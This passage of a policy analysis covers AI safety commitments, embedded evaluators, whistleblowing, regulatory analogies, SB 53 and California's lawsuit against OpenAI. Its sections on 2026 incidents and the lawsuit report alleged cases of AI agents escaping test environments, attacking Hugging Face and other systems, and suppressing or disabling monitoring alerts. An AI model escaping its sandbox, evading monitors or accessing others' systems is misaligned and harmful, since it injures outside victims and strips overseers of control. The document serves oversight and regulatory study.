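Employees can reveal problems that no official has thought of. OpenAI refused some of its researchers' requests for processors, and those researchers knew about the shortfall long before Fortune reported it.

The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 only two of the nine companies in its index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. The better policies cover breaches of the company's safety framework and let staff report anonymously, but even the leading companies scored close to zero on how reports should be investigated. Reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated people who spoke up in ways that were inconsistent with their policies.

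A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff need someone outside the company to turn to. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

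Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. An independent body could judge this if it could read the messages, but a published record can only show that the two sides disagree.

#### Audits

An auditor with access to OpenAI's computing logs could have worked out how much computing power the alignment team used, which would have been stronger evidence than the company's own report or an employee's memory. The auditor would still have had to choose between the two readings of the promise, so the audit would have been most useful if OpenAI had said in advance how it would calculate the 20%.

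Companies have been slow to invite audits. Miller observed that none of the original White House signatories used the word "audit" when they described their progress in late 2024. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offered to pay their outside testers, which may make the testers less willing to criticise them.

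### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An audit usually looks back at a question somebody has already framed, but an evaluator working inside the company could watch managers turn down a safety team's requests and ask them why. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

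Earlier arrangements were much more limited. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing power for informal pilots, but had not formally committed to letting it evaluate their models.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, drew criticism. Anthropic already ran a joint business group with the consulting company and said it would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

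Negotiations over publication were also difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By 15 October, however, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and that it compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

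The comparison with banks is limited because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its inspectors and send them away. METR is also the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

McCandlish said METR's November reports came from a separate project that had begun well before this promise, so they are not yet results of it.

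#### OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
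- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. Its terms are the best known because it published them. The main differences from METR's position at Anthropic are as follows:

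| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four set claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Publication | No veto over findings, and METR can publicly question redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
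| What staff say | METR had asked developers in general to allow private interviews | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly.

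OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said it gives "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge. Four outside assessors may well satisfy the Accord, which asks for an independent external auditor. But the programme seems to fall short of Altman's commitment, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary employee access.

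A commitment record would list Anthropic's promise as kept for one evaluator so far. It would list OpenAI's as weakened and include OpenAI's explanation that this is only a first phase. OpenAI's entry could change if the next phase gives assessors freer contact with staff.

Apollo's reports may be useful to a regulator even under the present terms. If OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. A regulator with the power to demand documents would then know which documents to request first.

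## Whether a poor record predicts harm and whether escalation improves conduct

A regulator that sends more inspectors to a developer because it broke a voluntary safety commitment assumes that developers that break commitments are more likely to cause harm later, and that closer inspections or heavier penalties will make them more careful. Either could be true without the other. Broken commitments might identify dangerous developers that would carry on as before whatever the regulator did. Or they might not predict harm, while inspections improve every developer equally, in which case the regulator could choose whom to inspect at random.

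AI developers have been making voluntary safety commitments for little more than three years, so most of the evidence comes from chemical plants, air pollution and nuclear reactors.

### How much a broken promise reveals

Careful companies sometimes break promises too, so how much a regulator can learn from a breach depends on how much more often careless companies commit one. With Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the regulator can calculate how much a breach raises the probability that a company is careless.

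Suppose that 20% of developers are careless, and that they break any pledge 60% of the time. Careful developers break a vague pledge, such as one to "prioritise" safety research, 30% of the time, because a grader can often find a reading that the company failed to meet. After a breach of the vague pledge, the chance that the developer is careless is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%.

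Now suppose the pledge is precise, such as four weeks' access for two outside laboratories before each release, and careful developers break it only 5% of the time. The chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%.

The calculation may be easier to follow with 100 developers, 20 of them careless:

| | Vague pledge | Precise pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developers that break it | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
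| Careful developers that break it | 24 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Careless share of those that break it | 33% | 75% |
| Careless share of those that keep it | 12.5% | 9.5% |

Careless developers break both pledges equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often careful developers break each one. Breaking a promise to pause while competitors carry on may be even weaker evidence than breaking the vague pledge. If competition makes careful developers break that promise as often as careless ones do, a breach leaves the estimate at 20%.

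Several vague breaches can together be strong evidence that a developer is careless. If each one doubles the odds of carelessness, four would raise the estimated probability from 20% to 80%. This calculation assumes the breaches are independent. If a single rushed launch caused all four, the regulator has learned little more than it would from one.

Grading errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose graders wrongly record a breach in 10% of the cases where a developer kept the precise pledge. They would then record a breach for 64% of careless developers and 14.5% of careful ones, and the regulator's estimate after a recorded breach would be about 52% instead of 75%. An error rate of 10% is plausible, since the two researchers who scored the White House commitments at first disagreed on about a quarter of their scores.

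The risk of harm also depends on how capable a developer's model is, not only on how careless the developer is. Suppose a careless developer has a 3% chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one has a 1% chance, and the average developer's chance is 1.4%. After a breach of the precise pledge, the chance is 2.5%, and after a breach of the vague one it is about 1.7%. An increase from 1.4% to 2.5% is a good reason for extra inspections. But if a more capable model triples the risk for any developer, a careful company with that model has a 3% chance of an accident, compared with 2.5% for a company that broke the precise pledge and has an ordinary model. A regulator that relied on records alone would inspect the less dangerous company first.

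### The AI incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 allow a rough comparison between developers' records and later harm. In July, for example, OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were outside the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks, including on foreign government databases that hold health information and on OpenAI's own systems. These claims are the state's allegations rather than court findings.

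Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests.

The four companies involved in such incidents had the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, which used evidence collected before the July attack. If a poor record were a good predictor, we would expect the incidents to have involved companies like xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral instead. If incidents had struck four of the index's nine companies at random, the chance of those four being the top four would have been 1 in 126. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it would be absurd to conclude that better safety practices cause break-ins.

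The more likely explanation is that the same companies build the most capable models. A model that is bad at hacking can't break into anything, however careless its developer. These companies also run more tests of dangerous abilities, and each test is another chance for something to go wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while it experiments with models. This can be justified, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, but it makes a secure test environment much more important.

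Disclosure also differs between companies. OpenAI itself told the California Attorney General's office about the more than 80 losses of control during its tests. A developer with worse monitoring might have had as many incidents without noticing any. According to the state, even OpenAI learned of its largest incident only from the victim.

These differences could mislead a regulator. Suppose Larkfield runs 100 hazardous tests a year, and 2% of them lead to an incident. It has two incidents a year and discloses a quarter of them, so the public hears of one every two years. Its rival runs 1,000 tests a year, of which 0.5% lead to an incident, and discloses all five. The rival appears to have ten times as many incidents, although each of its tests is a quarter as likely to lead to one.

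The number of tests matters for judging OpenAI too. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of one in 100 if it ran 8,000 tests, but one in 100,000 if it ran 8 million. Victims of an attack have no reason to care about that rate, and a company that runs more tests should make each test safer. But without the rate, a regulator can't tell whether a company had many incidents because it was careless or because it ran many tests. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents, which makes their severity hard to compare.

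Even with equally capable models and full disclosure, a few cases would prove little. Suppose five developers with poor records each had a 30% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and five with good records each had a 10% chance. The poor group would have more incidents in only about two years out of three, and the good group would have more in about one year out of ten. Although developers with poor records had three times the risk, someone who looked at a single year could conclude that records don't predict incidents, or even that good records go with higher risk.

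A specific entry in a record may be more useful than a company's overall grade. One example is the February dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked required safeguards against misalignment. Five months later, OpenAI lost control of agents that were good at hacking. A regulator that had followed up the dispute might have asked how the company monitored its test agents. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have stopped the July attack.

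The California case could eventually provide better evidence than a ranking of nine companies. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing after signs that its safeguards were inadequate. Proof that those lapses led to the attack would directly link a broken rule to harm.

### Chemical companies that promised to do better

The chemical industry has been making voluntary safety promises for much longer than AI developers have. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. In 1989, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution. Each company's chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which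 outsiders were not required to verify.

This is quite similar to how AI developers write and grade their own safety frameworks. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and branch of the industry.

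Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster.

The evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That method depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members.

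Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. Companies that already plan to clean up and struggling companies that want help might both join, and either would distort the comparison. They therefore looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly reduce pollution from a Dow plant in Louisiana.

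Their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership did not reduce pollution per employee, which they used as an imperfect substitute for pollution per unit of output. In several versions of the calculation, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to comparable plants. The average for all plants was falling by 6% a year, so such an increase would cancel about a year's progress. The method assumes that a company's improvements at one plant do not make it easier to clean up another, which may not be quite true.

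*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) uses signalling theory to explain why dirtier companies might join voluntary programmes. A public gesture separates good companies from bad ones only if it is too hard for the bad ones to fake. Most voluntary programmes are easy to join, so companies with something to hide can join too, and they may have more to gain from looking respectable. Signing the Seoul commitments was also easy, so a developer's signature gives a regulator little reason for trust until someone checks what the developer does afterwards.

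Neither study of Responsible Care recorded which members broke which promises, so they can't show whether a breach predicts pollution. They do give reason to doubt that promises without penalties improve conduct. The programme began to require third-party certification after 2002, but neither study covers that period.

### Past violators that report themselves

Toffel and Short's own study comes closer to testing whether a record predicts later conduct. Under the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company that looks for its own violations and reports them can receive a smaller penalty. Reporting a violation exposes a company to more scrutiny than signing a code does, because it tells the regulator where to look. Toffel and Short asked whether facilities that reported their own violations became safer.

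The researchers compared 688 facilities that had reported themselves with similar ones that had not, from a sample of almost 20,000. The facilities in each comparison belonged to the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The researchers then counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

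After a facility reported itself, its releases fell by 20% relative to the comparison group. This amounts to about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. But the improvement depended on the facility's past:

- Facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in that year or the previous two had 23% fewer releases.
- Facilities with at least one had 7% fewer, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

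A poor record therefore predicted that a new commitment to self-policing would achieve less. This is the best support here for treating Larkfield's next promise with more suspicion than its rival's, but it isn't conclusive because the difference between the two groups was only borderline statistically significant. Toffel and Short (2011) later published a journal version under the same main title, and its abstract reports the overall improvement but not the difference between the groups.

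A facility's self-report may also have been a sign that its managers had already decided to improve. The researchers found no difference in trends before the reports, which makes this less likely, but matching can't rule out a decision that didn't show up in the data.

The EPA seems to have drawn the same distinction. Regulators reduced inspections of self-reporting facilities with clean records, but did not significantly reduce them for those with poor records. Individual inspectors disagreed about how to interpret a self-report. One said she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them elsewhere. AI regulators would discourage disclosure if they reacted like the second inspector, and would reward it if they reduced inspections, as the EPA did for facilities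 with clean records.

### Escalating penalties for air pollution

The strongest evidence on whether escalation improves conduct comes from the EPA's treatment of repeat polluters under the Clean Air Act. For example, a Texas oil refinery that already had some minor violations leaked benzene and other chemicals in 2011 after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open. The EPA then classified it as a high-priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to the earlier ones, the fine was twice as large. The refinery kept paying larger fines until it made two investments in pollution control, and it returned to normal treatment in 2013.

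Blundell and colleagues studied this system using more than 2.3 million observations, each covering one plant for one quarter between 2007 and 2013. On average, regular violators had more inspections, higher fines and more new violations than plants in compliance, and all three were higher still for high-priority violators. This suggests that past violations predict future ones, though part of the pattern may arise because inspectors find more violations at plants they inspect more often.

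To estimate what escalation achieves, the researchers first used the timing of plants' investments to infer how costly plants find fines, inspections and new equipment. They then built a model in which each plant invests when doing so costs it less than further fines and inspections. Finally, they changed the rules in the model and calculated how plants would respond.

Blundell and colleagues simulated a system in which all violators faced the same fines, whether or not they were high-priority, and total fines stayed the same. In the published results, pollution damage rose by 164%. Keeping damage constant without escalation would have required 519% more in fines. In an earlier version of the study, ending escalation raised the number of high-priority violators to nearly 23 times the original level and more than doubled the number of inspections.

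Under the EPA's system, as in Harrington's model of watched firms, a plant has a reason to earn back normal treatment. If fines did not depend on a plant's record, one that put off needed repairs for years would pay no more per violation than a first-time violator.

The researchers also simulated a rule that many defenders of equal treatment would find attractive, which ignores a plant's record and fines it in proportion to the harm it causes. Under this rule, total fines had to be about five times as high to keep pollution at the same level. Escalation was therefore preferable, at least for a regulator that wants to keep fines low.

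Raising fines more steeply for high-priority violators made only a small difference to pollution. Most of the benefit came from having some escalation, so a lower threshold or a very severe penalty for one developer, such as Larkfield, might add little.

In one version of the model, high-priority status itself was equivalent to a fine of $10,900 per quarter for the average plant, perhaps because it harmed relations with neighbours. An investment in pollution control was equivalent to a fine of $480,000, so the status alone would take about 11 years to match that. The status worked because fines and inspections came with it. A published list of AI developers that broke their promises might also be unpleasant for them, but without fines or inspections it might be too weak to change an expensive decision.

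All these figures come from a model. The researchers did not observe the EPA abandoning escalation, and the results depend on plants weighing costs roughly as the model assumes. The results are still stronger evidence than theory alone, because the model's costs are based on what thousands of real plants did.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ties inspections to performance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a published escalation system for nuclear power plants since 2000. Every plant receives a basic inspection programme. The NRC colour-codes each inspection finding and each performance indicator, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Green means very little effect on safety, and white, yellow and red mean progressively more.

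Where it can, the NRC bases the colour of a finding on how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of more than one in a million per year is white, more than one in 100,000 is yellow, and more than one in 10,000 is red. A table called the action matrix then determines the response. In simplified form:

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Basic inspections only |
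| One or two white | An extra inspection, to check that the company has found and fixed the cause |
| One yellow, or several white in the same area | A broader inspection that looks for similar problems elsewhere in the plant |
| One red, several yellow, or serious problems that persist | A lengthy inspection of the whole plant and its management, and possibly binding orders |
| The NRC no longer trusts the company to run the plant safely | The plant may not operate |

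The thresholds for white, yellow and red findings are the same for all plants, whatever a company's record. The record changes how closely the NRC inspects the company. This system replaced one that critics had considered too subjective. Because the NRC publishes the table, a company can work out in advance what consequences a finding will have.

A company can receive an NRC finding for failing to meet a standard it set for itself, even if it broke no regulation. The finding's colour still depends on how much the failure affected safety. Under a similar rule for voluntary commitments, Larkfield's unfinished outside test would count against the company only as far as it increased the risk from the model, and a missed deadline for a report might not count at all.

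The industry also has a voluntary programme, in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations evaluates its members' plants. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. The institute had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute and thought it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". There were also few companies, and regulation reduced competition between them. AI developers are few as well, but they compete fiercely.

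It is hard to prove that the action matrix itself makes reactors safer. The NRC introduced it across the whole industry, so no comparable plants remained under the old rules. Plants with bad results also tend to improve without intervention. King and Lenox point out that a chemical firm that had an accidental release one year will probably look better the next. If a regulator stepped up inspections of Larkfield after its worst year and the company then improved, the inspections might have contributed nothing to the improvement.

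A good rating can also be wrong. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had rated the plant a good performer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a similar problem in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance allowed companies and officials to overlook what they did not want to know. The NRC's basic inspections of every plant are therefore essential, and a regulator of AI developers should not reduce inspections of highly rated companies to almost nothing.

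### Broken laws, broken promises and irreversible harm

Most of this evidence concerns companies that broke the law. A Clean Air Act violation is usually a breach of a precise rule that applied to every similar plant, and a government inspector with the right to enter the plant can establish it. It resembles the precise pledge in the Bayes example. Many entries in AI commitment records are closer to the vague pledge, and outside groups often have to judge them from what the company has published. A regulator that applied the EPA's results to those entries would be too confident about them.

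Responsible Care is the main exception, since its promises were voluntary, but it had almost no penalties. The facilities Toffel and Short studied volunteered to police themselves, but they reported violations of law. So none of these studies tests stricter oversight after a broken voluntary promise, which is the policy that supporters of escalation propose for AI. The NRC's treatment of self-imposed standards shows that such a policy can operate, at least where a regulator already has strong powers.

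The harms were also mostly recoverable. A refinery that leaks benzene does damage, but it can install better equipment and leak less the next year. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power because in both cases an accident could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. The possibility of such an accident strengthens the concern that escalation may come too late.

Suppose a developer has a serious lapse in 10% of years, and each lapse carries a one-in-100 chance of catastrophe. Over ten years the risk is about 1%. If escalation halves the number of lapses, the risk falls to about 0.5%. A 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills thousands of people may still be far too high, even though halving pollution would be an excellent result.

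### How to get better evidence about AI developers

King and Lenox measured everyday emissions because major accidents are too rare to judge a company by. An AI regulator could similarly track near misses, such as when an agent tries to leave its test environment and a monitor catches it before it reaches anyone else's systems.

Counting near misses would provide much more evidence. In the earlier example of five developers with poor records and five with good ones, the poor group could expect 1.5 serious incidents a year and the good group 0.5. If there were 20 near misses for every serious incident, they could expect about 30 and 10 near misses a year. The poor group would then have the higher count in almost every year, instead of two years out of three, so a single year might be enough to show whether records predict anything.

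For a fair test, researchers would have to finish assessing each developer's record before counting its near misses. Otherwise, they might interpret an ambiguous promise more harshly because they knew about the near misses. They would also need to compare developers whose models are similarly capable.

A regulator could separately test whether escalation improves conduct. It could randomly select some developers with a recent lapse for extra inspections and give the others the same inspections six months later. The results would be uncertain with so few companies, but chance improvements after a bad year would affect both groups alike. Random delays would be unwise for a company whose lapse had exposed an immediate danger.

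Counting near misses would work only if every developer had to report them under the same definition, along with the number of tests it ran. If reporting were voluntary, the most open companies would again appear the most dangerous.

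## What laws and courts already do with broken commitments

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large AI developers to report certain serious incidents and to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its framework can break the law. Much older laws can also penalize broken promises. Consumer protection law, for example, forbids companies to mislead the public, and on 16 November 2026 California used it to sue OpenAI over its assurances about safety.

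The laws in this table affect how closely a developer is checked and how severely violations are penalized. None of them appears to lower a threshold for a developer because of its past conduct.

| Law or agreement | Scrutiny | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish risk assessments and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaches of a developer's own framework |
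| California's Unfair Competition Law | A court can order a company to change its practices | $2,500 per violation, and the company may have to give up profits |
| US federal deception law | A settlement can require years of outside checks | Usually no fine for a first deception, but large fines for breaking a settlement |
| EU AI Act | Developers that don't sign the Code of Practice may get more requests for information | Commitments in the Code count when the European Commission sets a fine |
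| New York's RAISE Act | Developers publish frameworks and report incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord | Signatories hire their own auditors | None |

### What SB 53 makes binding

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law calls for more transparency in how developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A large developer must describe those thresholds in its framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework.

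California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer could face this penalty for failing to publish or update its framework or to report a critical safety incident, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. It could also face the penalty for failing to do what it promised in the framework.

Under SB 53, the company still decides what to promise. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires six weeks of outside testing before each release. If Larkfield releases a model after four weeks, it violates SB 53. But if it first changed the framework to require only four weeks, and published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, the same release would be lawful. The Seoul commitments also let companies change their approach if they explain the change, but SB 53 adds a deadline and a fine.

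The maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million. If two more weeks of testing would cost Larkfield $20 million in lost sales, it would save money by releasing early and paying the maximum fine, even if it were certain to get caught.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes. They also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. A company that reasonably but wrongly believes it has followed its framework can therefore say so without penalty, though it may still be fined for not following it.

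Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally, but they must send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. State officials may therefore know things about a developer's conduct that the groups compiling commitment records do not.

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) states that it is intended to create more transparency, but that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The law is therefore much better suited to exposing a weak framework than to strengthening it.

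### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that documented several of the disputed cases, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires, in May. In it the company committed to assess every new model for four kinds of risk:

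- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, meaning that a model escapes human direction.

OpenAI also committed to give each model a tier from one to three in every category, and to take different safety measures at each tier. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The documents it published with them included no tiers, so 12 were missing across three releases and four categories. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court treated each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

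OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document explained how its practices fitted the requirements of particular laws. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework and published the results.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, but whether their absence broke the law is harder to decide. OpenAI's answer is strongest on cyber offence, because it rated Astra as Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, and a reader learns about as much from that rating as from a tier. The answer is much weaker on loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess. Even if OpenAI assigned tiers internally, it would still have to explain why the public summaries contained no assessment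 of that risk.

The omission may matter more than most missing labels, because the tier determines which safety measures OpenAI must take. Without knowing the tier, outsiders can't tell whether the company took the right ones. But the Midas Project's accusation has no legal force on its own, because only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. The group can publish its analysis and hope that he acts on it.

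### Separate frameworks for legal compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one framework for their own safety decisions and another for legal compliance. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It said at the time that the voluntary policy could go beyond the law's requirements or differ from them.

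Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy overlap but differ in coverage. The framework includes cyber offence, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy of the time had no formal capability threshold. It also covers weapons, sabotage by AI systems, protection of model weights and incident response. The current voluntary policy includes the Frontier Safety Roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry.

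OpenAI's compliance framework adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its four categories match the risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess, so OpenAI can use one document in both California and the EU. But the Preparedness Framework defines its High and Critical levels in detail and contains the rules that OpenAI says guide its decisions. If OpenAI broke one of those rules, a court would have to decide whether SB 53 covered it.

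Companies have good reasons to keep two documents. Laws require particular topics in a particular form, and a company may want to try an ambitious policy that it isn't sure it can follow. But the company can then advertise the more ambitious document while accepting legal responsibility only for the other.

The division may not protect a company, though. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could meet that definition whatever its title. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Larkfield kept its testing promise out of the compliance framework but falsely announced that it had run the tests, it could still be liable.

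OpenAI specifically promised tiers in its compliance framework, the document where a breach is most likely to be illegal, then published nothing to show that it had assigned them. This doesn't fit the suspicion that companies write such frameworks only to limit their liability, because OpenAI could have left tiers out or promised to assign them only where appropriate. Poor coordination inside the company would explain the missing tiers at least as well as a legal strategy.

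### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state's lawsuit concerns OpenAI's assurances about how it tests dangerous models, including the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The claims remain allegations unless the state proves them.

#### The assurances

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in environments secure enough to prevent escape, and kept experiments under strict control with constant oversight. The state calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI allegedly breached its own policies.

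An AI-assisted summary in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

The state also relies on OpenAI's own publications. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This casts doubt on OpenAI's earlier claim of constant oversight, but it doesn't show that the company knew of the problem when it made the claim.

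#### The legal theories

California's complaint against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, and that its agents entered other organisations' systems without permission.

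The argument about misleading people is what gives a voluntary promise legal force. California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that any law required OpenAI to monitor its agents constantly. If Larkfield announces that staff watch its test agents day and night, but nobody watches them at night, the announcement is false even if no law requires a night shift. If Larkfield says only that it is "working to improve monitoring", deception will be much harder to prove.

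The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could lose on this claim even if it had never promised anything, and so could a company accused of letting its agents break into other people's computers. A victory for California on either ground would reveal little about how courts treat broken commitments, so the deception ruling will matter most here.

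#### The remedies

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and make its testing safe, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation. The penalty would apply to each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

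The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it counted each misleading communication, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

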